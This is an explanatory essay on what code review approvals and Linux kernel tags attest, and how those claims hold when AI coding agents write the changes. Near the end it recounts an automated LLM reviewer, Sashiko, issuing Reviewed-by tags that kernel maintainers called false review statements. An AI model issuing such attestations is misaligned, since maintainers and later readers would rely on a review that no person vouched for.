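# What a code review approval attests, and what still holds when an AI agent wrote the change

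## What is a code review approval, and what can it claim?

In code review, someone other than the author of an edit examines it before it is merged into a project's shared code. Most software companies do this in some form, as do large volunteer projects such as the Linux kernel. If the review goes well, the reviewer approves the edit by clicking a button or writing LGTM ("looks good to me"), and it can be merged. People who see the approval later may assume that someone read the code, understood it, checked that it works, or agreed to maintain it. Those are different things, and a team can work for years without settling which of them its approvals mean.

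### From an edit to a merge

A project keeps its source code in a repository, which stores the current files and a history of every edit to them. Developers on a team usually edit a separate copy and then propose the change to the others. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, calls this proposal a pull request, and its competitor GitLab calls it a merge request. Linux developers call it a patch, Google's engineers call it a changelist, and Meta's call it a diff. All these terms mean a change that has been proposed but not yet accepted.

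Suppose an online shop prints invoice dates in the wrong format, and a developer fixes this by editing twelve lines. She opens a pull request, which shows her colleagues the lines she removed, the lines that replace them, and a short description of the purpose. GitHub's *Why developer expertise matters more than ever in the age of AI* paraphrases a pull request as a question to colleagues: "I believe this improves the codebase, do you agree?"

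Automated tests usually run before a colleague reviews the change. These small programs run the code on chosen inputs and compare the result with the one the team expects, here perhaps an invoice dated 3 March. A pass means the code behaved as expected in the cases somebody thought to test, which is useful but quite limited. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* advises teams to finish the tests and other automatic checks before a person starts reviewing.

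Then a reviewer, often a colleague on the same team, reads the edited lines and comments on them. The author fixes what the reviewer objects to and the tests run again, and this repeats until the reviewer approves. Some files also have an owner, a person or team the repository lists as responsible for them, and a change to those files may need the owner's approval too. GitHub reads the list of owners from a file named CODEOWNERS. Google asks for three approvals, though one person can sometimes give more than one. After the last approval, somebody merges the change, adding it to the shared codebase. Other developers then build on those twelve lines, and customers receive invoices that depend on them.

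A coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests code, can take over the early part of this path. The directing developer, the person who gives the agent its task, describes the outcome in ordinary language. The agent then edits the files, runs the tests and opens the pull request. From there the usual procedure applies, and a human reviewer can accept, adjust or reject the agent's draft (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Although the procedure looks the same, the reviewer may be the first person to read the agent's code, whereas at least one person has worked through a handwritten change before review begins.

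### Permission and statement

A code review approval gives permission to merge a change. It also goes into the project's history, where later readers take it as a statement about the change.

On GitHub, a reviewer closes a review with one of three decisions. "Comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "Request changes" flags things the author should address, and "Approve" is defined as a signal "that the changes are ready to merge". These decisions are advice unless an administrator sets a rule that blocks merging until the required approvals have arrived. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is "purely informational" unless the repository has the relevant rule, and owners and administrators of a repository can merge a change that nobody has approved. The merge button now depends on another developer's approval only where someone has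 turned on that requirement, although GitHub's essay on reviewing in the age of AI describes a button that, from 2008 on, did not light up until another developer gave a thumbs-up.

The statement is much harder to pin down. "Ready to merge" is a verdict, and GitHub does not define what the reviewer must have done to reach it. People who were not there still rely on it, such as an auditor checking that the company controls its software, or an engineer searching the history for the edit that broke something. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss describes three things that could lie behind such an entry. One reviewer follows the change through to its effect on the running system. Another hurriedly approves four hundred lines because a colleague is waiting. In the third case nobody looks, because a rule merges routine updates automatically. Voss argues that all three leave an identical trace.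 That seems right for the careful and hurried reviewers but less so for the automatic merge, since the platform will often record a bot's account, and a reader who checks can see that no person took part.

An approval also applies to only one version of a change. Authors sometimes make further edits after the reviewer has approved. GitHub tells reviewers that they can dismiss their own approval if the change has altered significantly, and the change then needs a new review. But if the reviewer doesn't notice the edits, the history may show her approval on lines she never saw.

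The permission and the statement can each exist without the other. In *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object describes a client team that now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge, so a change can be merged without any person claiming anything about it. A senior engineer might also approve a change that already has all the approvals it needs. Her approval doesn't affect whether the change can merge, but anyone who reads the history later will see that she backed it.

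### The four claims

Asking what an approval states is easier once the candidates are separate. GitLab, in an older version of GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines*, required every merge request to go through review so that the code would be "effective, understandable, maintainable, and secure". That is a lot to hang on a single click, and it describes what the team hopes to get from review, which is not the same as what the approver asserts. An approver may be asserting any of the following:

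- that she read the change, meaning that she looked at every edited line in the version that the team went on to merge;
- that she understood it, meaning that she could explain what the code does, why it does it that way, and how it behaves when something goes wrong;
- that she vouches for its correctness, meaning that on her word the code does what it should and breaks nothing else;
- that she accepts ownership of it, meaning that she will answer for it after the merge, and repair it or undo it if it fails.

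Whether the approver read and understood the change is a fact about her. Correctness is a fact about the code, so she can vouch for it in good faith and be wrong. Taking ownership of the change is a promise about what she will do later, and inspecting the code beforehand can't show whether she will keep it.

Each claim can be true without the others, even in ordinary reviews. In a careful review, though, the reviewer often reads the change to understand it, understands it in order to vouch for it, and vouches for it before taking responsibility.

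Reading every line of a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. A new employee might read all of an edit to the encryption code and still be unable to say why the program replaces its keys once an hour. His colleague might review a change in which a script has renamed one function in 900 places. If she studies the script and spot-checks a dozen of the results before approving, she understands the change about as well as anyone could, though she has read little more than one per cent of it.

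A reviewer can vouch for a change without reading or understanding its code. Suppose an engineer whose laptop kept crashing under an old display driver installs the new version, works with it for a week and approves it. He has good evidence that the crash is gone, but it came from using the driver, not from looking at the code. A reviewer can also approve a change she has read and fully understands without vouching for its correctness. During an outage, she might approve a stopgap that she knows will miscount some orders overnight because she thinks a few wrong totals are better than a closed shop.

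Taking ownership of a change is separate from understanding it. A team lead may tell a junior developer to merge an emergency fix, approve it unread, and promise to handle any problems it causes. A database specialist on loan from another department may read, understand and vouch for a query, then never touch that system again. Sources also disagree somewhat about whose act should count as taking ownership. GitHub's essay holds the developer who presses the merge button accountable, whereas Voss would choose whoever approved the change. The person who merges the code, the person who approves it and the person who writes it may all be different.

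Everyone in these cases may have acted properly. But the platform records "approved" each time, so a reader who assumes the wrong claim will rely on something nobody asserted.

### Why the question is pressing now

Human teams have lived with this ambiguity for a long time. It was probably tolerable partly because the author still knew how a change worked, even if the approver had only skimmed it. When an agent writes the change, it is less likely that anyone on the team has that knowledge, and agents now do a large share of the work. More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The numbers come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own activity, and amount to 110 million pull requests in one month.

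The percentage measures how many changes agents started, not how much of the finished code they wrote, since a person may have rewritten their lines before merging. It also covers only agents that GitHub could detect, and Rojas reports that the company regards it as a minimum. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched 180 million repositories for traces of agents and found that no single method catches more than a fraction of the activity. For instance, a census based on pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose edit histories showed use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

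The share can be higher inside large companies. In Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai put it at 75% of all new code at the company, up from 50% the previous autumn. This figure covers all AI-generated code, not just code written by agents. Pichai described the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The mention of approval is meant to reassure, and how much it does so depends on which of the four claims those engineers were making.

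Approvers are also getting busier. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This suggests that reviewers in those firms were not simply approving agents' work without scrutiny. It is less clear what they believe their approval attests. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said that their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, sponsored the survey and has an interest in finding problems with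 review, but the true figure would have to be far higher for clear standards to be the norm.

### An invented example: the payment retry

In this invented case, an online shop takes card payments through an outside service, and some payments fail because the connection drops. A developer asks a coding agent to add code that retries failed payments. The agent changes 240 lines in the folders payments/, which holds the shop's payment code, and shared/http/, which holds the code many parts of the shop use to send network requests. All tests pass.

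The agent's change contains a serious mistake. It generates a new idempotency key for every attempt at a payment. Each payment request carries this key so that the payment service can recognise a repeated request. If the shop sends the same request twice with the same key, the service charges the card once and answers the second request with the result of the first. Suppose a customer pays $50, the service charges the card, and the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the shop. The shop's software registers a failure and tries again with a new key, so the service treats the second request as a new purchase and charges another $50.

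The tests miss this because they run against a stand-in for the payment service, which rejects the first attempt outright and accepts the second. A new key does no harm in that case. No test covers a charge that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost.

A peer of the directing developer reviews and approves the change. The owner of payments/ then approves it, which unlocks the merge, and the developer merges. Some weeks later a customer reports a double charge, and an engineer who wasn't involved in the change opens the history. She finds 240 lines, passed tests and two approvals. From these she can work out who unlocked the merge and when, but not whether either approver read the line that generates the key or knew what the key was for. She also cannot tell whether the owner meant that the retry was safe or only that the payments team would deal with the refunds.

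## What does "looks good to me" mean?

The peer who approved the payment retry may have typed only "LGTM". Its meaning depends on where she works, because projects define it differently and some hardly define it.

The origin of the phrase is unclear, but its use is better documented in Gerrit, an open-source review tool in which reviewers vote on changes and a favourable vote reads "Looks good to me". According to Gerrit's documentation, the Android Open Source Project invented this kind of vote to mean "I read the code and it seems reasonably correct". The reviewer claims only to have read the code and gives a cautious opinion on whether it works, without promising anything about what she will do later. Other projects have since documented stronger or quite different meanings.

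### Google's three approvals

At Google, an engineer who marks a change LGTM is asserting that the code does what its author says it does and that it is understandable. Google calls this a check of correctness and comprehension, and someone other than the author has to make it. A change that works can still fail the check if the reviewer can't understand it. Google values comprehension more than catching bugs because engineers read code many more times than they write it.

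A reviewer who calls code "understandable" is describing the code rather than saying that she understood it. In practice it is hard to assert one honestly without the other, since her main evidence that people can follow the code is that she followed it herself. *What to look for in a code review*, Advinans' copy of Google's guide for reviewers, tells them to look at every line assigned to them and to be sure they understand what all the code is doing. If the code is too hard to read, it says, they should wait for the developer to clarify it before they review it.

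Under the guide, reviewers may sometimes scan over data files and "generated code", but should not scan over a human-written function and assume it is fine. Applying the exception for generated code to an AI agent's work would be a poor reading, because the agent writes each change afresh. Skimming is reasonable when a fixed program generates the code, because an engineer can check the program once and expect it to behave the same way next time.

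The other two of Google's three approvals come from an owner of the affected directory and from someone with "readability". The owner accepts the change into the directory, and the person with readability confirms that the code follows the style and best practices of its programming language. Readability is a certification that engineers earn through training, separately for each language, so a change in Java needs approval from someone with Java readability.

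One reviewer usually gives all three permissions. An author who owns the code and has readability in its language already has two and needs only a colleague's LGTM. An intern with neither needs all three, but a single owner with readability can give them. When two people share the review, the peer usually reviews the code in detail first, and the owner then considers whether it belongs in that part of the codebase.

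Google's review tool, Critique, has separate stamps for LGTM and Approval, which Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs explain in *Critique*. With an LGTM, the reviewer states that she has reviewed the change, believes it meets Google's standards, and thinks it is okay to merge once the author has addressed any unresolved comments. With an Approval, she states that "as a gatekeeper, I allow this change to be committed to the codebase". The two stamps only partly separate the reviewer's judgment of the change from permission to merge it, because merging also requires an LGTM.

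Critique used to have two more ratings, "LGTM++" and "Needs More Work", which Google dropped to keep the scheme simple. Reviewers can now object only by writing a comment about something specific, which Sadowski and colleagues credit with improving the culture of review. But an enthusiastic LGTM now looks the same as a reluctant one unless the reviewer explains it.

### Approving an imperfect change

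A reviewer can sincerely give an LGTM and still think the change has flaws. Google tells reviewers to favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). Google also asks reviewers to defer to the author when several approaches are equally good, so an LGTM doesn't mean that the reviewer would have written the code the same way.

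Under this standard, a reviewer can still reject a feature she doesn't want in her system, even if it is well built, and she shouldn't accept a change that makes the system's code health worse. The standard also doesn't excuse a known bug like the one in the payment retry. A reviewer who noticed that the code could charge a customer twice could not honestly say that it did what its author claimed.

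The standard also seems to make the fourth claim, ownership, when it says, in the copy published by Slab, that "a reviewer has ownership and responsibility over the code they are reviewing". This sentence explains why reviewers may insist on consistent, maintainable code, but it doesn't commit them to repairing the code if it fails a month later. *The purpose of code review*, adapted from Google's text for the Tidyverse, a family of packages for the statistical language R, seems to address this difficulty. It changes "has" to "often has" and adds that a reviewer who also maintains the software will have to look after the code from then on. This is more accurate, because that responsibility comes from being the maintainer, regardless of who approved the change.

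### LLVM: speaking for the other reviewers

The LGTM rule in LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, mostly concerns other people's feedback. Before giving an unqualified LGTM, a reviewer must go through all the earlier discussion, make sure the author has addressed everyone's feedback, and conclude that the other reviewers "will almost surely be satisfied". LLVM wants community consensus on design decisions, and it makes the approver responsible for being reasonably sure that consensus exists.

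None of the four claims quite covers this. Suppose a reviewer has checked every line of a patch and is confident that it works, but suspects a colleague will dislike the design. She could honestly make the first three claims, but under LLVM's rule she still shouldn't write a plain LGTM. She should write something like "LGTM, but please wait for" followed by the colleague's name.

The rule also affects who may approve. People who don't know the LLVM community well enough to judge consensus can review patches but should leave the final approval to others, and LLVM expects whoever gives it to have the right to merge changes. One approval is enough unless the pull request has required reviewers, but at least one technical expert in the affected area should review every patch. Authors may not treat silence as consent. If an approval comes very quickly, LLVM considers it polite to wait at least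 24 hours so that people elsewhere in the world can object.

The developer remains responsible for her patch. She has to respond to comments that arrive after the merge and revert the patch promptly if someone raises a serious enough concern.

### Gerrit's votes

In Gerrit, a reviewer scores a change from -2 to +2. A +1 reads "Looks good to me, but someone else must approve", and a +2 reads "Looks good to me, approved". Gerrit describes the two as basically the same opinion from people with different authority, so a +2 doesn't necessarily express more confidence. Contributors without the final say can give at most +1, while those who decide how the project develops can give +2, so a project lead can give +2 after ten minutes even if a volunteer who spent a day testing the patch might be limited to +1.

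By default, one +2 allows the merge and any -2 blocks it. Votes aren't summed, so a change with five +1s and no +2 can't be merged. In *How to config 1+1=2 Code-Review with Submit Requirements?*, Du (2022) wanted two +1s to count as approval and had to override the default settings.

Gerrit lets each project decide what a vote means. According to *Working with gerrit*, from the Dogtag PKI project, which develops software for managing digital certificates, a +1 can come from someone who isn't a core reviewer, or from a core reviewer who likes the patch but feels that "its not really my area". A later reader can't tell from the +1 alone whether the reviewer lacked authority or expertise.

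Gerrit has a separate label for test results, Verified, which the Android project invented to mean that the code compiles and passes basic tests. Automated tools often cast that vote. A favourable Code-Review vote therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer ran anything.

### GitHub's verdicts and Kubernetes' /lgtm

GitHub lets reviewers decide their own reasons for approving a change, and it puts few limits on who can approve. Anyone with read access to a repository can review a change, as GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains, and on a public project that includes strangers. If a repository requires approvals from people with permission to edit it, an outsider's approval still appears on the page but doesn't count toward the requirement. Authors can't approve their own pull requests.

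If a repository's rules let "Request changes" block a merge, the block lasts until the same reviewer approves the change. Her approval may mean that she reviewed the whole change again, or only that the author fixed what she objected to, and GitHub records "Approve" in both cases.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, uses GitHub but adds its own review procedure. When a reviewer is satisfied, she types /lgtm in a comment, and a bot called Prow adds a label to the pull request. Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* lists what reviewers should look for, including correctness, general code quality and style. Prow's *Reviewers and Approvers* says the label is "normally given when the code has been thoroughly reviewed". That is a higher standard than GitHub's for approval, though "normally" allows for exceptions.

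A separate command, /approve, is reserved for the owners of the files. The bot also treats an owner's /lgtm as an /approve, so the effect of /lgtm depends on who types it. The Kubernetes project discourages owners from relying on this, partly because it wants at least two people to look at each change. It also discourages members from giving an /lgtm on code they were never asked to review, but the bot accepts those too.

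### Approvals that cover less than they seem to

An approval may fall short of its written meaning even when that meaning is clear, often because the reviewer approved with comments still outstanding. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* asks reviewers to spend long enough on a change to be certain that their LGTM means "this code meets our standards". The same page encourages "LGTM With Comments" in some situations, especially when the author is in another time zone and would otherwise lose a day. The author then makes the remaining edits and merges without another round of review. In Critique, the author can mark the comments as resolved, and the reviewer may never check. LLVM reviewers can also approve on condition that the author makes minor updates before merging or sends a follow-up patch afterward.

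In effect, the reviewer is approving a version that doesn't exist yet. Sadowski et al. defend the practice as a way to show and build trust between colleagues, which is reasonable when the reviewer knows the author's work. That defence is less convincing when an agent makes the final edits. Suppose the peer reviewing the payment retry had written "LGTM, but please keep the same key for every attempt". The directing developer could have passed this to the agent, glanced at the result and marked the comment as resolved. The peer would have been relying on the developer to check the fix, but the developer might have just trusted the agent.

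Some approvals cover only part of a change. When several reviewers each look at different files, Google's guide asks them to note in a comment which parts they reviewed. For large automated edits, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere it appears, Google encourages local reviewers to flag only problems specific to their own code, because other people have already reviewed the process that generates the edits. Even hundreds of these LGTMs shouldn't count as independent endorsements of that process.

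Projects differ in how they treat an approval when the author edits the change afterwards. GitHub can cancel approvals when someone pushes new code to a pull request, but only if this setting is on for the repository. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this setting, buggy code can reach the main codebase unreviewed, or an attacker can add something dangerous just before the merge. Kubernetes requires reviewers to renew an /lgtm whenever the pull request changes, and its automation system, Prow, removes the label when a new commit arrives. Google's review tool, Critique, never requires a second LGTM, however large the later edits are.

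Gerrit lets each project decide which votes carry over to a new version. The setting that comes with Gerrit keeps a Code-Review vote if the author has only moved the same edit onto a newer copy of the codebase without conflicts. A -2 vote carries over to every new version until the reviewer changes it.

The effect of the lines under review can change even if the author leaves them alone, because other people keep editing the code around them. GitHub extended its optional cancellation of approvals to cover some of these cases (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023). An approval now lapses if the merge base, the most recent version that the author's copy and the shared code have in common, moves and brings in new changes. The same update also stopped GitHub from combining approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same commit and had the same destination,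 which had allowed a change to be merged even though no single pull request had the approvals it needed.

Some reviewers write only "LGTM", without saying what they checked, and some teams more or less ask for this. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* tells developers always to sign off with a brief comment such as "Ready to merge", which makes the decision clear but not the grounds for it. Under LLVM's rules, a bare LGTM should be the strongest kind, because a reviewer with doubts is supposed to add a qualification. Google's guide similarly implies that a reviewer who covered only some of the files should say so. But a reviewer who skimmed the change and ignored these rules leaves the same comment as one who reviewed it carefully.

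Review tools record a little more than the verdict. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes how reviewers can mark each file as "Viewed" and track their progress with a progress bar. Critique has a similar checkbox, which it clears when the author edits the file. These features help a reviewer keep her place in a long change, but they are weak evidence that she read it, because she can tick a box without looking at the file.

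### The written rules compared

The table covers a peer's approval given without reservations. "Not stated" means that the written rule doesn't specify whether approval includes the claim, so an individual reviewer may still intend it.

| Approval | Read the change | Understood it | Vouches for correctness | Accepts ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: LGTM | Yes, every assigned line | Yes | Yes, the code does what its author claims | Unclear: "ownership and responsibility", but no stated duty after the merge |
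| LLVM: LGTM | Implied; the explicit duty is to read the discussion | Not stated | Not stated | No, the patch's developer remains responsible |
| Gerrit: +1 or +2 | Yes in Android's original meaning; projects can change it | Not stated | Tentatively: the code looks right to the reviewer | Not stated |
| GitHub: Approve | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kubernetes: /lgtm | Yes, normally a thorough review | Not stated | Partly: correctness is among the things to look for | Not stated |

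## What do Reviewed-by, Acked-by and Tested-by certify in Linux?

Linux kernel developers review patches by email, without an "Approve" button. An author sends a patch to a public mailing list, and other developers reply there. The maintainer of that part of the kernel then decides whether to pass the patch on towards the mainline, the main version that Linus Torvalds publishes. A developer who wants the history to show her part in a patch offers a trailer, which kernel developers usually call a tag. It is a line such as "Reviewed-by: Name" at the end of the message that describes the change. Reviewing, accepting and testing a patch each have their own tag, so the history separates actions that GitHub would record as a single approval.

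### How Reviewed-by got a definition

In 2007, the Signed-off-by tag already had a formal meaning. A developer who adds it certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that she has the right to submit the patch. Reviewed-by had neither a formal definition nor an agreed meaning, although developers had discussed it at that year's kernel summit and it had appeared on a few patches since. In *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight* (2007), Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, wrote that the tag hadn't yet "brought a whole lot of value to the process". He drafted a "Reviewer's statement of oversight", modelled on the Certificate, and asked the mailing list whether it came close to what people understood by the tag.

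People understood the tags differently. Jan Engelhardt thought Reviewed-by was for a maintainer or other "important" person who had looked at the patch in depth, while Acked-by and Tested-by let "random people" say what they liked or disliked, or what they had experienced. H. Peter Anvin (2007) replied that an "unimportant" person could also review a patch, and do the maintainer a valuable service. Anvin thought that no tag indicated the authority of the person giving it, and that each was only as good as the trust others had in that person.

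Jeremy Fitzhardinge (2007) also wanted to keep Reviewed-by open, because the kernel had too few reviewers. He suggested that experienced developers mentor new reviewers or review their reviews. He rated Tested-by above Acked-by "because its empirical". A tester had at least exercised the patch and found that it "didn't explode", which Fitzhardinge valued as much as an actual review. Someone who gave an Acked-by generally had no objection to the idea but "may not have read beyond the changelog", the description at the top of the patch.

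Corbet posted a second draft the same day, which defined all the tags. Its definition of Acked-by was close to Fitzhardinge's: the acker knew about the patch and didn't object, but hadn't necessarily reviewed it in detail. Corbet agreed with Anvin about who may review. "Any interested reviewer (who has done the work)" could offer a Reviewed-by, and those words are still in the kernel's documentation. But the documentation also says that tags from people known for thorough reviews in the area will normally improve a patch's chances of acceptance.

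### What the reviewer states

The current statement, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, has four clauses. In the first, the reviewer states that she has carried out a technical review to evaluate whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the mainline. Judging whether a patch is appropriate involves more than looking for bugs. Vlastimil Babka (2026), a kernel maintainer, describes review as also agreeing with the larger design and agreeing that the change makes sense at all.

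The reviewer then states that she has passed any problems, concerns or questions back to the submitter, and that she is satisfied with the response. Neil Brown thought in 2007 that this was more detail than the statement needed. Corbet answered that the process was "crucially important", because Reviewed-by "shouldn't be a rubber stamp". The clause gives later readers something to check, since a reviewer's concerns should be in the list's public archive, but a reviewer who looked quickly and had no questions also satisfies it.

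In the third clause, the reviewer states that she believes the patch is worthwhile and "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion", even if it could still be improved. The word "known" limits her statement to issues that she or others have noticed. Google's reviewers apply a similar standard when they approve an imperfect change that improves the codebase.

In the last clause, the reviewer says she believes the patch is sound but, unless she has stated otherwise elsewhere, doesn't guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or work properly in any given situation. This is weaker than Google's LGTM, with which a reviewer asserts that the code does what its author says. If the payment retry had been a kernel patch, a reviewer who examined it properly but missed the new idempotency key could have given an honest Reviewed-by, and the double charges would not have made her statement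 false. If she had noticed the key, she would have had to raise it and get a satisfactory answer before giving the tag.

### Acked-by, Tested-by and Signed-off-by

Acked-by records that someone accepts a patch without having helped prepare it or handled it on its way to the mainline. Maintainers often use it for patches that touch their code but that someone else forwards. According to the kernel documentation, the acker has "at least reviewed the patch", which is more than Corbet's 2007 draft required. But the person merging a patch will sometimes turn an informal "yep, looks good to me" into an Acked-by, so the acker may not have chosen the tag. The documentation advises asking for an explicit ack instead.

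If a patch touches several parts of the kernel, a maintainer's ack usually covers only the part that affects her own code. An ack of the payment retry from the maintainer of shared/http/ would not cover the payment code, where the mistake was. The tag doesn't show this limit, and the documentation refers readers who are in doubt to the original discussion on the list.

In 2025, Linux 6.14 widened the group of people who may give an Acked-by tag (*Merge tag 'docs-6.14'*). The change came from Miguel Ojeda's *clarify Acked-by and introduce "# Suffix"* (2025), which argued for accepting the tag from people who may not have done a deep technical review or may not be kernel developers. Examples are the person who originally wrote the code that a patch modifies, and a developer of graphics software outside the kernel who acks a new interface to say that she finds it sound and well enough documented.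 Ackers can add a short note after their name, the "# Suffix", to explain what sort of ack it is. The change makes the tag more useful, but an ack without a suffix is a little harder to interpret.

Tested-by means that the person named has successfully tested the patch "in some environment". Maintainers can see from the tag that some testing took place, and it also credits the tester and helps people find testers for later patches. The definition doesn't require the tester to say which machine she used or what she tried. If a colleague had run the payment retry against the same stand-in payment service as the original tests, she could truthfully have given a Tested-by for code that charged customers twice.

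Signed-off-by is the only one of the four tags that every patch must carry. It records that the signer helped write the patch or pass it along, not that the signer judged its quality. The sequence of sign-offs should show the route the patch took to Torvalds. A maintainer who forwards a patch signs off on it whether or not she also adds a Reviewed-by or Acked-by, so sign-offs alone don't show how closely anyone examined it.

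### How tags follow a patch

Reviewers and testers usually give their tags in replies on the mailing list. When the author posts a new version of the patch, she is supposed to include the Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags she has received. If the patch has changed substantially, the tags may no longer apply and she should remove them. The author decides this herself, whereas Kubernetes' bot removes an /lgtm whenever a new commit arrives.

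She should usually mention the removal in her notes on what changed between versions. These notes go below a line of three dashes, and the software that applies the patch discards them. The permanent history therefore includes the remaining tags but no record that a reviewer's tag was removed. To find that out, a reader has to search the mailing list archive.

In May 2026, the kernel maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski had to decide whether tags given to one version of a small documentation patch still applied to the next. The second version of *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person* (2026) added the words "with known identity" to a rule about Reviewed-by. The first version had received three Acked-by and two Reviewed-by tags. Kozlowski kept all five because he assumed the addition was in the spirit of the earlier text, and he noted that nobody on the list had objected. Keeping Babka's Acked-by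 was clearly fine, since Babka supported the intent "whether that's achieved with this particular wording or differently". Keeping the two Reviewed-by tags is harder to justify, because a reviewer judges whether a particular text is ready, although few people would call three extra words a substantial change.

The 2025 changes also made clear that maintainers who sign off on a patch may decide which tags to accept.

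### The tags against the four claims

The table shows what each tag asserts by its written definition. "Not stated" again leaves open what an individual developer means by it.

| Tag | Read the change | Understood it | Vouches for correctness | Accepts ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed-by | Yes, as part of a technical review | Implied, since she judges the patch sound | As an opinion only; she gives no guarantee | Not stated |
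| Acked-by | At least reviewed it, perhaps only her own part | Not stated | Not stated; she accepts the patch | Not stated, though ackers often maintain the code already |
| Tested-by | Not stated | Not stated | Only for what she tested, in her environment | Not stated |
| Signed-off-by | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; she certifies the right to submit |

Reviewed-by is the strongest evidence that someone read and understood a patch, but Tested-by may be equally good evidence of whether the code works. Running a patch can expose faults that nobody would notice by reading it, while a reader can catch faults that an ordinary test is unlikely to trigger, such as one that appears only when a network connection drops at the wrong moment. Fitzhardinge thought every patch should ideally have both.

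In practice, these tags carry more responsibility for a change than their definitions state. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), who helps run the kernel's development infrastructure, describes adding oneself to a change through a tag as a "binding responsibility". Many kernel tools add the people named in Reviewed-by tags as recipients of later messages about that code, so a reviewer can expect questions if it breaks. She has a duty to be reachable, and perhaps to help, but the Reviewer's statement does not require her to repair or revert the patch.

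### Which tags fit an agent-written patch?

None of the definitions depends on how the author produced the code. Tested-by keeps its meaning most easily on an agent-written patch, because a week of running a driver without a crash is the same evidence whoever wrote the driver. Acked-by keeps its meaning too, at least when a maintainer uses it to say that the kernel should have the feature, but readers then learn very little from it about the agent's code.

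Reviewed-by also makes sense as long as a person does the review, but the clause about the submitter's response becomes harder to satisfy when an agent wrote the patch. If a reviewer asks why a driver releases a lock early, a submitter who wrote the driver can explain her reasoning, but one who had an agent write it may pass the question to the agent and paste its answer into an email. The reviewer can still check whether the explanation is right, but can no longer infer from a fluent reply that the submitter understands the patch.

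The reviewer should at least know that an agent was involved, because the kernel now requires submitters to disclose their use of coding assistants, as Corbet notes in *add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*. The policy that came with Linux 7.0 bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel* (2026).

### Can an AI tool give a Reviewed-by?

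Since May 2026 the kernel's documentation has reserved Reviewed-by for people. The rule arose from a dispute over Sashiko, an automated reviewer that uses a large language model to examine every patch sent to the main kernel list. Its developer, Roman Gushchin, tested it on 1,000 recent kernel issues and found that it caught 53% of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed (LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*).

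Developers were looking for a way to credit Sashiko before the dispute began. In March 2026 Theodore Tso (2026), who maintains the ext4 file system, considered "Reviewed-by: Sashiko:Gemini 3.1 Pro", which names the tool and its model, but thought it a poor fit. Human reviewers offer the tag once they agree that all their concerns have been resolved. Some of the problems Sashiko reports are false alarms that the author rightly ignores, and Tso did not expect that language models would soon have the kind of agency needed to agree that these can be ignored.

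Sashiko began sending Reviewed-by tags anyway when it found nothing wrong. Kozlowski objected on 16 May in *Stop false review statements* (2026), pointing out that the Reviewer's statement uses "I" and that the documentation calls the tag "a statement of opinion". Guenter Roeck, who had agreed to the emails for the hardware-monitoring code, answered that no rule forbade the tags. Roeck trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews, and had seen it find real bugs in patches that already had a Reviewed-by. Neither gave counts, but Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives, while Roeck estimated that the same share were true positives.

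Those estimates cover the problems that Sashiko reports, but it sent a Reviewed-by when it had nothing to report, so the share of bugs it misses matters more here. In Gushchin's own test, it missed 47% of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, but a clean result from Sashiko is still weak evidence that a patch is sound. Kozlowski pointed to a one-line patch that had received Sashiko's tag and still wasn't good enough for the maintainer.

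In the same discussion, Jani Nikula, a graphics developer at Intel, said that maintainers learn how much a person's tag is worth from that person's record as a reviewer. The quality of a Sashiko review depends on which model is running and how much computing it uses, and both can change while the name stays the same. A maintainer can check a bug report from Sashiko against the code, but when it reports no problems, she can't tell how rigorous the review was. Nikula added that changes to parts of the graphics code must involve at least two people, and that Reviewed-by is one way to record this.

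Gushchin paused the tags the same day. They were only meant to save maintainers a visit to Sashiko's website. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suggested reporting clean results in ordinary text that the kernel's tools would not pick up as a tag, and Gushchin accepted. Kroah-Hartman (2026) had already agreed with Ryabitsev that automated tools shouldn't add such tags.

Corbet (2026), who wrote the statement, was less sure than Kozlowski that the existing text settled the matter. Corbet said automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar" in 2007, so the wording did not address them. But Corbet had been thinking of human reviewers and found adding bots "a stretch". Corbet suggested a separate "Scanned-by" tag, and another developer proposed "AI-analysed-by". Tso later pointed out that Scanned-by would not show what the scan had found, and preferred a link to the discussion. Kozlowski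 saw no reason to store either tag, since the kernel's history doesn't list other tools that check a patch and find nothing wrong.

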